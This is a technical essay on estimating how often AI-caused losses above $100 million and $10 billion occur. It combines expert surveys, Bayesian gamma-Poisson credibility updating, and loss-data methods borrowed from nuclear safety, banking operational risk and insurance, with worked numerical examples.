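The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to choose between averages when it estimated how often large pipes break in reactors. A broken pipe can drain the water that cools the core, and the NRC wanted a frequency for a revision of its rules on emergency cooling. American plants had had small leaks, but none of their largest pipes had ever broken, so the NRC could not calculate the frequency from operating records. Its report NUREG-1829, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the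 Elicitation Process* (2008), describes how a panel of 12 experts estimated the frequencies of six sizes of break.

Some of the experts first calculated break frequencies for a few base cases, which were particular pipes under specified conditions. In individual interviews, the experts then estimated how much more or less likely other breaks were than these base cases, giving a low, middle and high value. Someone estimating AI losses could similarly ask how many losses above $100 million there will be for each one above $10 billion, though the base case would be much weaker.

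The experts broadly agreed about what causes pipes to break, but their numerical estimates varied widely. The NRC combined the estimates using geometric means, which were close to the panel's median. It tested how much the results depended on its choices, such as the correction for overconfidence, and found that the averaging method mattered most, since arithmetic averaging could give much higher frequencies. The NRC therefore did not recommend one set of estimates for every use. Its decision is a sensible precedent for AI, where experts disagree at least as much.

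### How far AI forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. An analyst who looks only at the spread of best guesses will therefore miss much of the uncertainty.

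The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey of May and June 2026. The median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. At a steady rate, the experts' 62% corresponds to about 0.04 events a year, or one in 25 years. This rate can't be used as the frequency of $10 billion losses, because a single plane crash that killed 50 people would count and could cost far less.

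Another question was about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The XPT asked about the same kind of event in 2022, and Hadshar and the institute published the results. These are the median answers:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
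| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2030, the two groups in the XPT differed by a factor of 35. The LEAP experts' answers for 2100 are five times as high if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Anyone asking experts for a frequency should therefore specify how capable AI will be, or ask for a separate estimate for each level of capability.

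Estimates from selected groups can be even further apart. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who already disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

The 2026 Delphi study produced much higher numbers than these for the near future. Saeri and colleagues report an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if mitigation stayed as it was, and 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% if organisations and governments took cost-effective precautions. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, since a million deaths is far fewer than 10% of humanity. The Delphi study also reports means while the XPT and LEAP figures are medians, and a few very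 high answers can raise a mean without affecting the median. Selection may matter too, because some experts nominated themselves and all rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried.

### What short-run accuracy can show

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the XPT questions that now have answers, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This is good evidence for asking several people, even if their errors are correlated.

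Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. An algorithm that always predicts no disaster will have an excellent record until the first disaster. We would need many rare losses, or many similar risks where at least some losses have occurred, to distinguish good forecasters of rare losses from lucky ones.

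The XPT tried to get around this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The AI experts who did best at this gave a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts, but only five experts were in the top group. Hadshar and the institute warn that superforecasters may have scored well because they are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other. Reciprocal scoring also can't expose a mistake that everyone shares.

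There is little reason to weight superforecasters above AI experts on this question, or the reverse. With equal weights, the two groups' median XPT estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 have an arithmetic mean of 0.18% and a geometric mean of 0.06%.

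## Combining records and judgement on how often disasters happen

Counting incidents and averaging experts' judgements gives an analyst two estimates of the same frequency. Banks often combined theirs using a weight that an expert had picked, one of several practices that Shevchenko and Wüthrich call ad hoc. In *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007) quote a risk executive who said in 2006 of mixing a bank's own data with outside data, "I don't think anybody has a solution for that at the moment". Bayesian statistics offers a solution in which the weight depends on how much evidence each source contains.

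### The gamma-Poisson update

Suppose that events happen at a rate of λ per exposure-year and that their number follows a Poisson distribution. The analyst doesn't know λ, so λ needs a prior. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, which covers all positive rates and has a density proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ).

Here a is the shape and b is the rate, in exposure-years. The mean is a/b and the standard deviation is √a/b. An analyst can choose a and b from experts' answers or from other organisations' losses.

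The record consists of n events in T exposure-years. The Poisson probability of such a record is proportional to λⁿ e^(−Tλ). Bayes' theorem tells us to multiply this by the prior:

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × λⁿ e^(−Tλ) = λ^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+T)λ).

The result is another gamma distribution, with shape a + n and rate b + T, so the posterior mean is (a + n)/(b + T). In effect, the prior is an imaginary record of a events in b exposure-years, and the analyst adds the real record to it.

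We can split the posterior mean into two parts:

(a + n)/(b + T) = [T/(b + T)] × (n/T) + [b/(b + T)] × (a/b).

If we write Z for T/(T + b), this becomes

posterior mean = Z × (n/T) + (1 − Z) × (a/b).

So the posterior mean is a weighted average of the record's own rate and the prior mean, and Z is the credibility weight.

In the invented example, suppose the prior for losses above $100 million has a = 2 and b = 4, so its mean is 0.5 a year. The record has one event in 3 exposure-years. Z is then 3/7, or 0.43, and the posterior mean is 0.43 × 0.33 + 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.43 a year. (Z and the posterior mean are equal here by coincidence.) If the prior is right, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between 0.09 and 1.03. The range from the record alone was 0.008 to 1.9. Most of the narrowing comes from the prior, which already had a 95% range of 0.06 to 1.4.

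Z depends on the length of the record but not on the number of events in it. The record gets half the weight when T equals b, and in this example it would need 36 exposure-years to get 90%. Unrecorded losses reduce the record's weight. If only half of all such losses enter the record, the 3 exposure-years count as 1.5, Z falls to 0.27, and the posterior mean rises to 3/5.5, or 0.55.

Nuclear analysts learn the same calculation. In one NRC training exercise, industry data on losses of outside power give a gamma prior with a shape of 1.58 and a rate of 43.96 years, for a mean of 0.036 events a year. One plant has had one such event in 9.2 years, or 0.109 a year. Z, the weight on the plant's own record, is 0.17, and the plant's posterior mean is 0.049 a year. The plant's record raises the estimate by about a third, although its own rate is three times the industry's.

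The whole posterior matters for forecasts, and its mean can mislead. In the invented example, the chance of no loss above $100 million in the next ten exposure-years is

((b + T)/(b + T + 10))^(a+n) = (7/17)³ = 7%.

A Poisson distribution with a fixed rate of 0.43 would make it 1.4%, because a fixed rate doesn't allow for the true rate being much lower. It also doesn't allow for a much higher one, so the distribution underestimates the chance of three or more losses in a single year (1.0% instead of 1.6%).

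### Priors when nothing has happened yet

The invented record has no losses above $10 billion, so n is zero and the posterior mean is a/(b + T). This estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of prior. The table compares four invented priors for these losses.

| Prior | a | b | Yearly rate after 3 exposure-years without a loss | Yearly rate if a loss follows in the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
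| Weak (all rates equally plausible) | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Informative | 2 | 200 | 0.0099 | 0.015 |
| Sceptical, narrow | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| Sceptical, wide | 0.1 | 100 | 0.0010 | 0.011 |

Under the weak prior, a rate of 50 a year is at least as plausible as a rate of 0.01, so the prior implies a $10 billion loss every three years.

Three exposure-years without a disaster lower the informative estimate by only 1.5%, and it would take 200 such years to halve it. Someone who already thought AI disasters were rare should therefore barely change their mind on hearing that none has happened, although people sometimes argue that this means disasters must be unlikely.

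The two sceptical priors both start with a mean of 0.001 a year, and three exposure-years without a loss barely change it. The first loss, however, multiplies the mean by roughly (a + 1)/a, which is 2 for the narrow prior and 11 for the wide one. A sceptic therefore has to decide how sure they are about the rate, as well as how low it is.

A longer record can change the estimate more. In *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, Lewis (1984) started with a prior that approximated the results of a large US study of reactor safety, then updated it on the observation that no reactor core had melted yet. The mean probability fell by a factor of 2 to 4. In a gamma model, a reduction of that size would require a record one to three times as long as the imaginary record that the prior represents. But the count of zero was debatable, since part of the core at Three Mile Island had melted in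 1979. With a prior shape of 1, counting that accident would have doubled the estimate, which is enough to cancel a twofold reduction.

### An early attempt with reactor core melts

In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) had already combined a record with judgement to estimate how often reactor cores melt. They treated the same safety study, directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, as the opinion of an expert who might be wrong.

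Their record covered 310 American reactor-years without a melt, but it included a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a near miss that they counted as 0.03 melts. The study's most likely frequency was one melt in about 67,000 reactor-years. After considering the study's critics, Apostolakis and Mosleh judged that this frequency was probably ten times too low. Their adjusted estimate carried the same weight as a record of one melt in 6,667 reactor-years. When they combined it with the real record, the mean frequency was one melt in about 6,000 reactor-years, and the most likely was one in about 57,000.

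Easterling (1980) pointed out in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency* that the second figure is suspicious. The most likely value was close to the study's original figure, which Apostolakis and Mosleh thought was ten times too low, and 310 reactor-years is too little evidence to justify such a change.

The cause was the gamma distribution they had used to represent the record. It had a shape of 0.12 and a rate of 120 reactor-years, so its density was proportional to λ^(−0.88) e^(−120λ). A record with n melts contributes a factor of λⁿ, so Easterling interpreted the exponent as minus 0.88 core melts. This negative count nearly cancelled the one melt that represented the study and its critics.

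Apostolakis and Mosleh thought this distribution was cautious because its mean, one melt in 1,000 reactor-years, was ten times the rate they had calculated from the record. But a gamma distribution with a very small shape parameter puts most of its probability close to zero. Half of their distribution's probability lay below one melt in about 63,000 reactor-years, and 5% lay below one in 13 trillion. The wide sceptical prior in the table above has the same problem. Anyone who uses such a prior should check its percentiles, because the problem cannot be seen from the mean.

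In their 1980 *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method"*, Apostolakis and Mosleh agreed that they had given too much weight to very low frequencies. They said comparing the result with their earlier judgements would probably have revealed the problem, and presenting several posteriors might have avoided the criticism. The error affected the most likely frequency much more than the mean. Martz's *Corrigendum* used the same opinion and 310 reactor-years without a melt to calculate a mean of one melt in about 3,500 reactor-years. This is 1.7 times their mean frequency, while his most likely frequency is eight times theirs.

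Martz had also objected to Apostolakis and Mosleh's whole approach. In *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method* (1979), he argued that the opinion belonged in the prior and the data in the likelihood, the factor by which Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior, and that they had reversed the two. Reversing them doesn't change the product. The problem was the factor of λ^(−0.88), which would have distorted the result equally whether it was called part of the prior or part of the likelihood.

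Apostolakis and Mosleh also argued that the data themselves involve judgement. Their *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method"* (1979) compares two readings of the record of emergency shutdown systems in reactors. The NRC counted one failure in 7,908 trials, while one of the electricity industry's interpretations was no failures in 114,332 tests. By the rule of three, the industry's reading gives an upper limit of about 1 in 38,000, and the NRC's estimate is nearly five times that limit. Analysts of AI incidents have the same problem when they decide which losses an AI system materially caused.

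Rasmussen told Congress about the analysis, and Easterling complained that he had used it to support the safety study. According to Apostolakis and Mosleh, Rasmussen quoted only their upper estimate and warned that it involved subjective judgements. But the safety study was one of the inputs to the analysis, so agreement between the two would not have independently confirmed the study. Similarly, if an analyst combines several opinions and one is an AI developer's own risk estimate, agreement with the combined result does not independently confirm that estimate.

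### Expert opinion as a third source

The gamma-Poisson update combines two sources, a prior and a record. Lambrigger and colleagues add a third, expert opinion. They base the prior on industry-wide data and treat each expert's opinion as an imperfect measurement of a bank's true rate.

In their model, an expert's estimate d follows a gamma distribution with mean λ. Its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 1/√k. If k is 4, for example, the expert's typical error is half the true rate. As a function of λ, the probability of the estimate is proportional to λ^(−k) e^(−kd/λ). Multiplying the earlier posterior by one such factor for each of M experts gives a new posterior proportional to

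λ^v e^(−wλ − f/λ), with

v = a − 1 − Mk + n,

w = b + T,

f = k × (the sum of the M opinions).

This is a generalised inverse Gaussian distribution. The term −wλ makes very high rates implausible, and −f/λ does the same for rates far below the experts' estimates. As k approaches zero, the experts' opinions become uninformative and the estimate reduces to the ordinary credibility formula.

The mean is

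√(f/w) × K_{v+2}(2√(wf)) / K_{v+1}(2√(wf)),

where K is a modified Bessel function, which statistical software can calculate. The most likely value is easier to work out by hand:

(v + √(v² + 4wf)) / 2w.

Suppose one expert thinks that losses above $100 million happen once a year, and k is 4. In the invented example, v = −2, w = 7 and f = 4. The most likely rate is 0.63 a year and the mean is about 0.72, compared with 0.43 without the expert. If four such experts give the same estimate and we treat them as independent, v = −14 and f = 16, and the mean rises to about 0.87. If one in a hundred of these losses exceeds $10 billion, including the four experts changes the estimate for losses of that size from once in 233 years to once in 115.

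A single expert moves the mean about halfway from 0.43 to 1.0. The shift is this large because, by setting k to 4, we assumed that the expert's coefficient of variation was only 50%, while the prior and the record together leave one of 58%. The choice of k therefore matters as much as the expert's answer.

Lambrigger and colleagues suggest estimating k from the spread of the experts' opinions, by dividing their mean by their standard deviation and squaring the result. For two experts who think a $10 billion loss happens once in 30 years and once in 3,000, this gives a k of about 0.5, which sensibly gives their opinions little weight. But the four experts who all say 1.0 have no spread, so k would be infinite and the record would not affect the estimate. Shevchenko and Peters mention that insurance regulators often set a minimum for experts' uncertainty, as in Switzerland's solvency test.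 AI analysts could do the same, with a much higher minimum.

### Fifteen simulated years

Lambrigger and colleagues illustrate their model with an imaginary bank whose true rate is 0.6 losses a year. The industry prior has a mean of 0.5 and a two-thirds chance that the rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. The bank's one expert says 0.7 in one version and 0.4 in another, with k = 4 in both. A computer drew 15 years of losses from a Poisson distribution. The first four years happened to have none, and the whole period had ten. The formulas give these estimates:

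| Sources | After 4 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 0 | 0.67 |
| Prior and record | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Prior, record and an expert who says 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Prior, record and an expert who says 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

An expert is useful mainly while the record is short. After four years, even the expert who is too optimistic improves the estimate, because the bank has been lucky and its record is more misleading than the expert. By the fifteenth year, the estimate with no expert is the closest to 0.6.

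This is an easy test for the model. It uses a single simulated sequence, the losses really do follow a Poisson distribution with a constant rate, and both experts' estimates are within a third of the true rate. If the expert had said 6.0 or 0.06, the estimate after four years would have been about 1.5 or 0.15, respectively. Both are further from the true rate of 0.6 than the 0.32 the bank would have got without an expert. AI experts can disagree by a factor of 100, so some of them must be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

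Lambrigger and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes experts are right on average, and they think only a regulator, who can see the whole market, might notice a bias. They also acknowledge that the posterior keeps narrowing as data accumulates, as if the bank could eventually know its rate exactly. Because politics, the economy and the law keep changing the true rate, they suggest a minimum for the remaining uncertainty, such as 5%.

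### Experts who have seen the incidents

The model also assumes that experts form their opinions without using the record. This is implausible for AI disasters, because a $100 million loss would be in the news and the experts would probably have discussed it for weeks.

Suppose an expert starts with a prior of a = 1 and b = 1, hears about the one loss in 3 exposure-years and updates correctly. The expert's distribution now has a = 2 and b = 4, the same as the prior in the invented example. If the analyst takes this distribution as the prior and updates it on the same record, the analyst counts the loss twice. The correct mean is 0.5 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The analyst gets 0.43 and 0.25, so the mean is only slightly wrong but the standard deviation is about 30% too small.

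An analyst who knows exactly how the expert used the record can subtract it, which gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the shape and 4 − 3 = 1 for the rate. In practice, nobody will know this. An expert who found the incident shocking may have given it far more weight than Bayes' theorem would. Shevchenko and Peters say that when experts have seen the data, the analyst should model the opinions and the data jointly, but this requires a formula for how the incident changed the experts' minds.

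Analysts could instead use forecasts that experts made before the incident, which several surveys of AI risk have archived. However, these forecasts also predate the newest systems, and a forecast from 2022 may be a poor guide to the AI of 2026. Alternatively, analysts could use the experts' current opinions and leave the record out of the calculation. This loses little information because the record contains only one event in 3 exposure-years, but it leaves analysts with no way to check the experts' opinions.

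### Experts who share errors

In the invented example, treating the four experts as independent raised the mean from 0.72 to 0.87. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they count as about 1.4 independent experts, and the mean is only about 0.76. An unlimited number of such experts would raise it only to 0.78. Lambrigger and colleagues recognise this problem. In their model, the estimate approaches the experts' average as the panel grows, but they would probably question this in practice because experts' errors are related.

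An analyst who sets the correlation too high will ignore some real expertise. Setting it too low seems worse, because it makes the analyst overconfident and also reduces the weight given to the incident record.

The experts' estimates can also share errors with the prior. If the prior came from a survey of AI researchers and the panel consists of AI researchers, the analyst counts much the same opinion twice. Lambrigger and colleagues largely avoid this because they base their prior on losses recorded at many banks.

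### A rate that changes

Apostolakis and Mosleh wrote in 1980 that treating the rate of core melts as constant was "a significant subjective decision". That decision can change the estimated rate by a factor of about 20, even with the same data. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted ten core meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years, with the three at Fukushima as one. A constant rate gives one meltdown in about 1,500 reactor-years. When they let the rate follow a trend, it fell by about 11% a year, and the estimate for 2011 was one in about 31,000.

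The assumption also determines how much a new disaster should change the estimate. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tried two gamma priors from official safety studies, equivalent to one meltdown in 3,500 reactor-years and one in 10,000. Fukushima raised the first estimate by 7% and the second by 8%. With the falling trend, Fukushima more than tripled the estimate, and in a third model, which gives old data less weight, it raised the estimate tenfold.

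AI changes much faster than reactors do. Counting in exposure-years corrects for growth in use, but an exposure-year of chatbot use in 2023 can carry a very different risk from an exposure-year of agent use in 2026.

A simple way to discount old data is to multiply both a and b by a number below 1, such as 0.8, before adding each new year. The multiplication leaves the mean unchanged but widens the distribution. With a factor of 0.8, the posterior mean in the invented example is 0.37 if the loss happened in the first of the three exposure-years and 0.45 if it happened in the last. Without discounting, it is 0.43 in both cases.

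Discounting has a serious drawback for rare disasters. It reduces the weight of the prior as well as the old data, so an analyst can become much more confident simply because the original reasons for concern have been discounted. Suppose we start with a = 2 and b = 4, and 20 exposure-years pass without a loss. The ordinary update lowers the mean to 0.083, or once in 12 years. With a discount of 0.8 a year, the mean falls to 0.0046, or once in 217 years.

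We could discount only the record and keep the prior at full strength. The mean after 20 quiet exposure-years is then 0.22, and more quiet years would hardly lower it. This is safer but makes it almost impossible to learn that AI has become less dangerous, unless the analyst also updates the prior. With either method, someone has to choose the discount, and we cannot tell from a record with one event which value is right, so it would be sensible to try several.

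*Dynamic operational risk* (Peters, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2009) lets the rate vary at random from year to year. Shared causes, such as new technology or regulation, can raise several risks at once. A varying rate suits AI incidents, whose monthly counts vary far more than a Poisson distribution with a constant rate would allow. But the model treats years as independent, so it does not include a lasting trend. It also needs many more assumptions and heavy computer simulation, and the paper leaves applying it to real data for later work.

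Shevchenko and Peters describe a simpler option, in which an expert can replace a and b with new values when a bank introduces a policy that affects its losses. An AI analyst could do this whenever a developer adds an important safeguard. But every product launch comes with new safeguards, so a developer who may reset the numbers each time can remove the effect of any record it dislikes. An outside analyst should make the change, and should also publish the estimate without it.

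### When the prior and the record conflict

The credibility formula averages the prior and the record even when they are almost incompatible. Suppose a sceptic expects a loss above $100 million only once in 1,000 years, with a = 1 and b = 1,000. After one loss in 3 exposure-years, the sceptic's posterior mean is 2/1,003, or about once in 500 years. The formula gives no sign that the prior may be wrong.

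To check for conflict, the analyst can calculate how likely the prior made a record at least this extreme. For a gamma prior, the chance of at least one event in T exposure-years is

1 − (b/(b + T))^a.

This probability is 67% under the prior with a = 2 and b = 4, so the loss was no surprise. It is 0.3% under the sceptic's prior, so the sceptic should reconsider that prior.

Nuclear safety has a similar conflict. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) compares past accidents, which imply about one major accident in 10,000 reactor-years, with engineers' safety models, which imply one in a million. For a fleet of 400 reactors, the first rate means one accident every 25 years and the second means one every 2,500 years. If the safety models had been right about all past reactors, the chance of at least two major accidents, such as Chernobyl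 and Fukushima, in 14,500 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 10,000. The models may still be right about the newest plants, but averaging the two figures would hide why they differ.

The check is easy to run but can miss a poor prior when the record is short. Three exposure-years without a $10 billion loss are compatible with almost any prior, so passing the check is weak evidence that the prior is sound. If the prior fails, an analyst who changes it to fit the record and then updates it on the same record has used the data twice. It is better to decide what would count as a conflict, and what to do about it, before looking at the data.

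One way to do this is with a mixture prior, in which the analyst combines two or more gamma distributions and gives each a probability. The analyst then uses the record to update each distribution in the usual way, and raises the probability of those that predicted the record best. For example, someone could put 90% on the sceptic's prior and 10% on the one with a = 2 and b = 4. The chance of exactly one loss in 3 exposure-years is 0.3% under the first and 28% under the second. Such a loss therefore changes this person's estimate much more than the sceptic's, raising the probability of the second prior to 91% and the overall mean to 0.39 losses a year.

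The drawback of the mixture prior is that the estimate can depend heavily on how a single incident is classified. If investigators conclude that AI did not materially cause the loss after all, the record has no events, the probability of the second distribution falls to about 4%, and the mean drops by a factor of 36, to 0.011 a year. With the plain gamma prior of a = 2 and b = 4, the same conclusion would lower the mean only from 0.43 to 0.29. An analyst who uses a mixture prior therefore needs to publish the estimate both with and without any disputed loss.

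## Borrowing loss data from other organisations and technologies

The prior in the invented example, a gamma distribution with a = 2 and b = 4 for the yearly rate of losses above $100 million, still has no supporting evidence. An analyst can base such a prior on external data (loss records from other organisations, sectors or technologies). Banks have long had to borrow data this way, because a bank still in business has usually never had the kind of loss its capital must cover.

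### Public collections and consortia

Public collections list losses reported in newspapers, trade journals and similar sources. Commercial vendors sell these collections, and some banks compile their own. In a consortium, members share all their losses above a threshold. Banking risk professionals founded the consortium ORX in 2002, and its *Global Banking Loss Data Service* now has more than a million losses from over 80 banks, worth over €500 billion in total. Members submit their losses in a common format and see each other's only in anonymised form.

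In 2008 the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, surveyed 42 banks that were using the AMA or were serious candidates for it. Its *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) reports that 71% of them used vendors' data, 48% belonged to a consortium and 33% kept their own collection of public losses.

Like the AI incident databases, a public collection misses more small losses than large ones, so it exaggerates the share of losses that are enormous. But it names the company and describes what happened, which helps an analyst judge whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. A consortium has a much fuller record of small losses, but its records are anonymous and leave out much of this detail. The Basel Committee points out that a consortium also misses the large losses of banks that never joined.

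The data may also omit organisations that a loss destroyed. Barings Bank could not have submitted its rogue trader's losses to ORX, because it collapsed seven years before ORX existed. Suppose 100 firms operate for ten years and a $10 billion loss ruins five of them. The 95 survivors have 950 firm-years of records without such a loss, from which the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of about one in 317 firm-years. The true rate was about one in 200, which is above that limit.

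The sources also record losses only above different minimum sizes. *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) gives typical thresholds of $1 million for vendors and about $10,000 for consortia. It mentions that banks often fitted one distribution to their own and external losses combined, which distorts the fit if the thresholds differ. Suppose a bank has 1,000 losses above $10,000, of which 10 exceed $1 million, and adds 90 losses from a vendor, all above $1 million. The share of losses above $1 million rises from 1% to about 9%. The simplest remedy is to discard every loss below the highest threshold, but this removes most of the data.

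### Partial pooling

In the invented example, an analyst who ignores all outside records estimates a rate of 0.33 a year. Merging all the records assumes that every source has the same true rate. Partial pooling is a compromise that assumes each source has its own true rate, drawn from a common distribution. That distribution is the prior, and its spread determines how much the analyst borrows from the other sources.

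If the sources' true rates have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, the gamma prior has

b = m/s² and a = m²/s².

The observed rates vary more than the true ones, because chance also affects how many losses each source records. Suppose several comparable sources have 4 exposure-years each, and their observed rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The observed variance is 0.25, of which chance alone would produce 0.5/4 = 0.125. That leaves a variance of 0.125 for real differences, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. This gives a = 2 and b = 4, the prior in the invented example.

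If the true rates differed much more, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the same record of one loss in 3 exposure-years would count for twice as much:

| Standard deviation between sources | a | b | Credibility weight of the record | Posterior mean | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 to 1.20 |

This is reasonable, because sources that differ are weak evidence about a new case. The wider prior has such a small shape parameter that half of its probability is on rates below 0.09 a year. It therefore describes a group in which most sources hardly ever have such losses and a few have them very often.

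A handful of sources is too few to show which row of the table is right. If there are five sources and their observed rates vary roughly normally, a measured standard deviation of 0.5 is compatible with a true one from 0.3 to 1.4. The low end is less than chance alone would produce, so the sources' true rates might not differ at all. An analyst with so few sources should calculate the estimate with several values of s.

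### From risk cell to bank to industry

Bühlmann and colleagues apply partial pooling at two levels. The smallest unit is the risk cell, which is one type of loss in one line of a bank's business. Basel II has eight business lines and seven types of loss, so a bank can have 56 cells, many of which will have very few large losses. They supplement each cell's data with data from the bank's other cells, and the bank's data with data from the industry.

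Their example is an imaginary bank with ten cells, each with ten losses above $1 million. They estimate each cell's tail index, which is lower when the tail is heavier. Estimated from each cell's own losses alone, the indices range from 1.28 to 6.96. Cell 2 has the lowest, largely because of a single $9 million loss, while cell 7 has the highest because none of its losses exceeded $1.6 million.

For a cell with K losses, the credibility weight is

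(K − 2) / (K − 1 + m²/s²),

where m is the bank's average index and s² is the variance between its cells. Here m is 3.157 and s² is 1.116, so the weight is 8/(9 + 8.93), or about 0.45. Each cell's estimate is therefore 45% its own and 55% the bank's.

The bank's own weight depends on the sum of its cells' weights, 4.46, and on how the variance between cells compares with the variance between banks, which the example assumes to be 0.9:

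4.46 / (4.46 + 1.116/0.9) = 0.78.

The example also assumes an industry average of 5.0. The bank's index therefore rises to 0.78 × 3.157 + 0.22 × 5.0, or about 3.56, and every cell's estimate rises with it. In this model, the share of losses above $1 million that also exceed $10 million is 10 to the power of minus the index. The table gives the index and this share for the two extreme cells:

| | Own losses only | With the bank's other cells | With industry data too |
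|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 1.28 (1 in 19) | 2.32 (1 in 210) | 2.54 (1 in 350) |
| Cell 7 | 6.96 (1 in 9 million) | 4.86 (1 in 72,000) | 5.08 (1 in 120,000) |

Ten losses are too few to support the estimate that only one in 9 million of cell 7's large losses will exceed $10 million. Pooling makes this estimate far more cautious, but it also makes cell 2 look much safer, and the industry data then make both cells look safer still. If the industry average came only from banks that had survived, or from a consortium that the worst-hit banks never joined, the bank's estimates would reflect those banks' good luck and could understate its own risk.

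In this model, experts specify only how the cells differ from each other, for example that losses in one cell are twice as frequent as in another, and the data determine the overall level. An AI version could use coding agents, customer-service chatbots and other applications as its cells, and replace the bank with AI as a whole and the industry with digital technology. Experts could then judge whether coding agents cause more large losses than chatbots without having to estimate how many either will cause.

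The model has no time component, although risks change even in banking. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) says that banks reported their lowest losses in five years, yet the severity of one type of event tripled. The model also assumes that large losses in different cells are independent. It does not specify how to decide which risks are similar enough to group together, which is the hardest part for AI.

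### What could stand in for AI disasters

Cyber losses, software outages and industrial accidents each resemble AI disasters in some respects. Cyber losses include deliberate attacks and data theft, and criminals already use AI for both, but most cyber records contain little information about systems that cause harm without an attacker. Software outages provide some of that information and show how one faulty update can stop thousands of companies at once, though ordinary software does not choose its own next step. Industrial accidents have the best records of exposure, such as reactor-years, and include deaths as well as financial losses, but factories and power plants usually fail one at a time.

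Loss frequencies from any of these records are hard to apply to AI, because there is no obvious way to convert a year of running a chemical plant or using accounting software into an exposure-year of AI use. Loss sizes transfer more easily. A company that loses its customer database will pay about the same to recover it whether an employee or an AI agent deleted it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly argues that the legal exposure when a chatbot reproduces copyrighted text is not fundamentally different from the exposure when a human employee does so.

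Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) follow this division in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, their paper on insuring AI agents. AI agents have no history of settled insurance claims yet, so they use other records as "anchors" for severity and explicitly not for frequency. They collected 31 public events with known costs, from $812 for a chatbot that misinformed an Air Canada passenger to $2.3 billion for the 2024 cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare. They also sorted 10,037 public cyber incidents into their categories of loss, and all but one fitted at least one category. This is a weak test, because the categories are broad and 93% of the incidents counted as exposure of private or secret information.

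Many banks had made the same choice. In the Basel Committee's survey, 45% of banks used external data to estimate the severity of rare, large losses, but only 17% used them to estimate how often such losses occur.

The anchors are less helpful for losses above $10 billion, because none of the 31 comes close to that size. Of the 14 that Xu and colleagues list individually, ten exceeded $100 million, but an analyst can't conclude that most losses do, because the researchers chose events to cover a range of sizes. Only the two smallest of the 14 involved chatbots. The large ones came from causes such as data breaches, malware and a trading firm's faulty software.

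The list also divides some events by company. It gives losses of $300 million each for the shipping company Maersk and FedEx's subsidiary TNT, both from the 2017 NotPetya malware. For the security company CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, it includes only the $500 million that Delta Air Lines said it had lost, a disputed figure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the total US losses from that update at tens of billions of dollars. An analyst working from company-level records could therefore miss a $10 billion event, even if every affected company had reported its loss. The analyst has to add up the losses that share a cause before estimating severity.

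### What insurers' data could add

Insurers know what their customers' accidents cost, which public AI incident databases rarely record. They also have decades of claims data for negligence, faulty products and copyright infringement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends combining these records in a shared database. US insurers may legally pool claims data, but they have often preferred to keep it as a competitive advantage. In cyber insurance, major insurers only formed CyberAcuView, a partnership to share data, in 2021.

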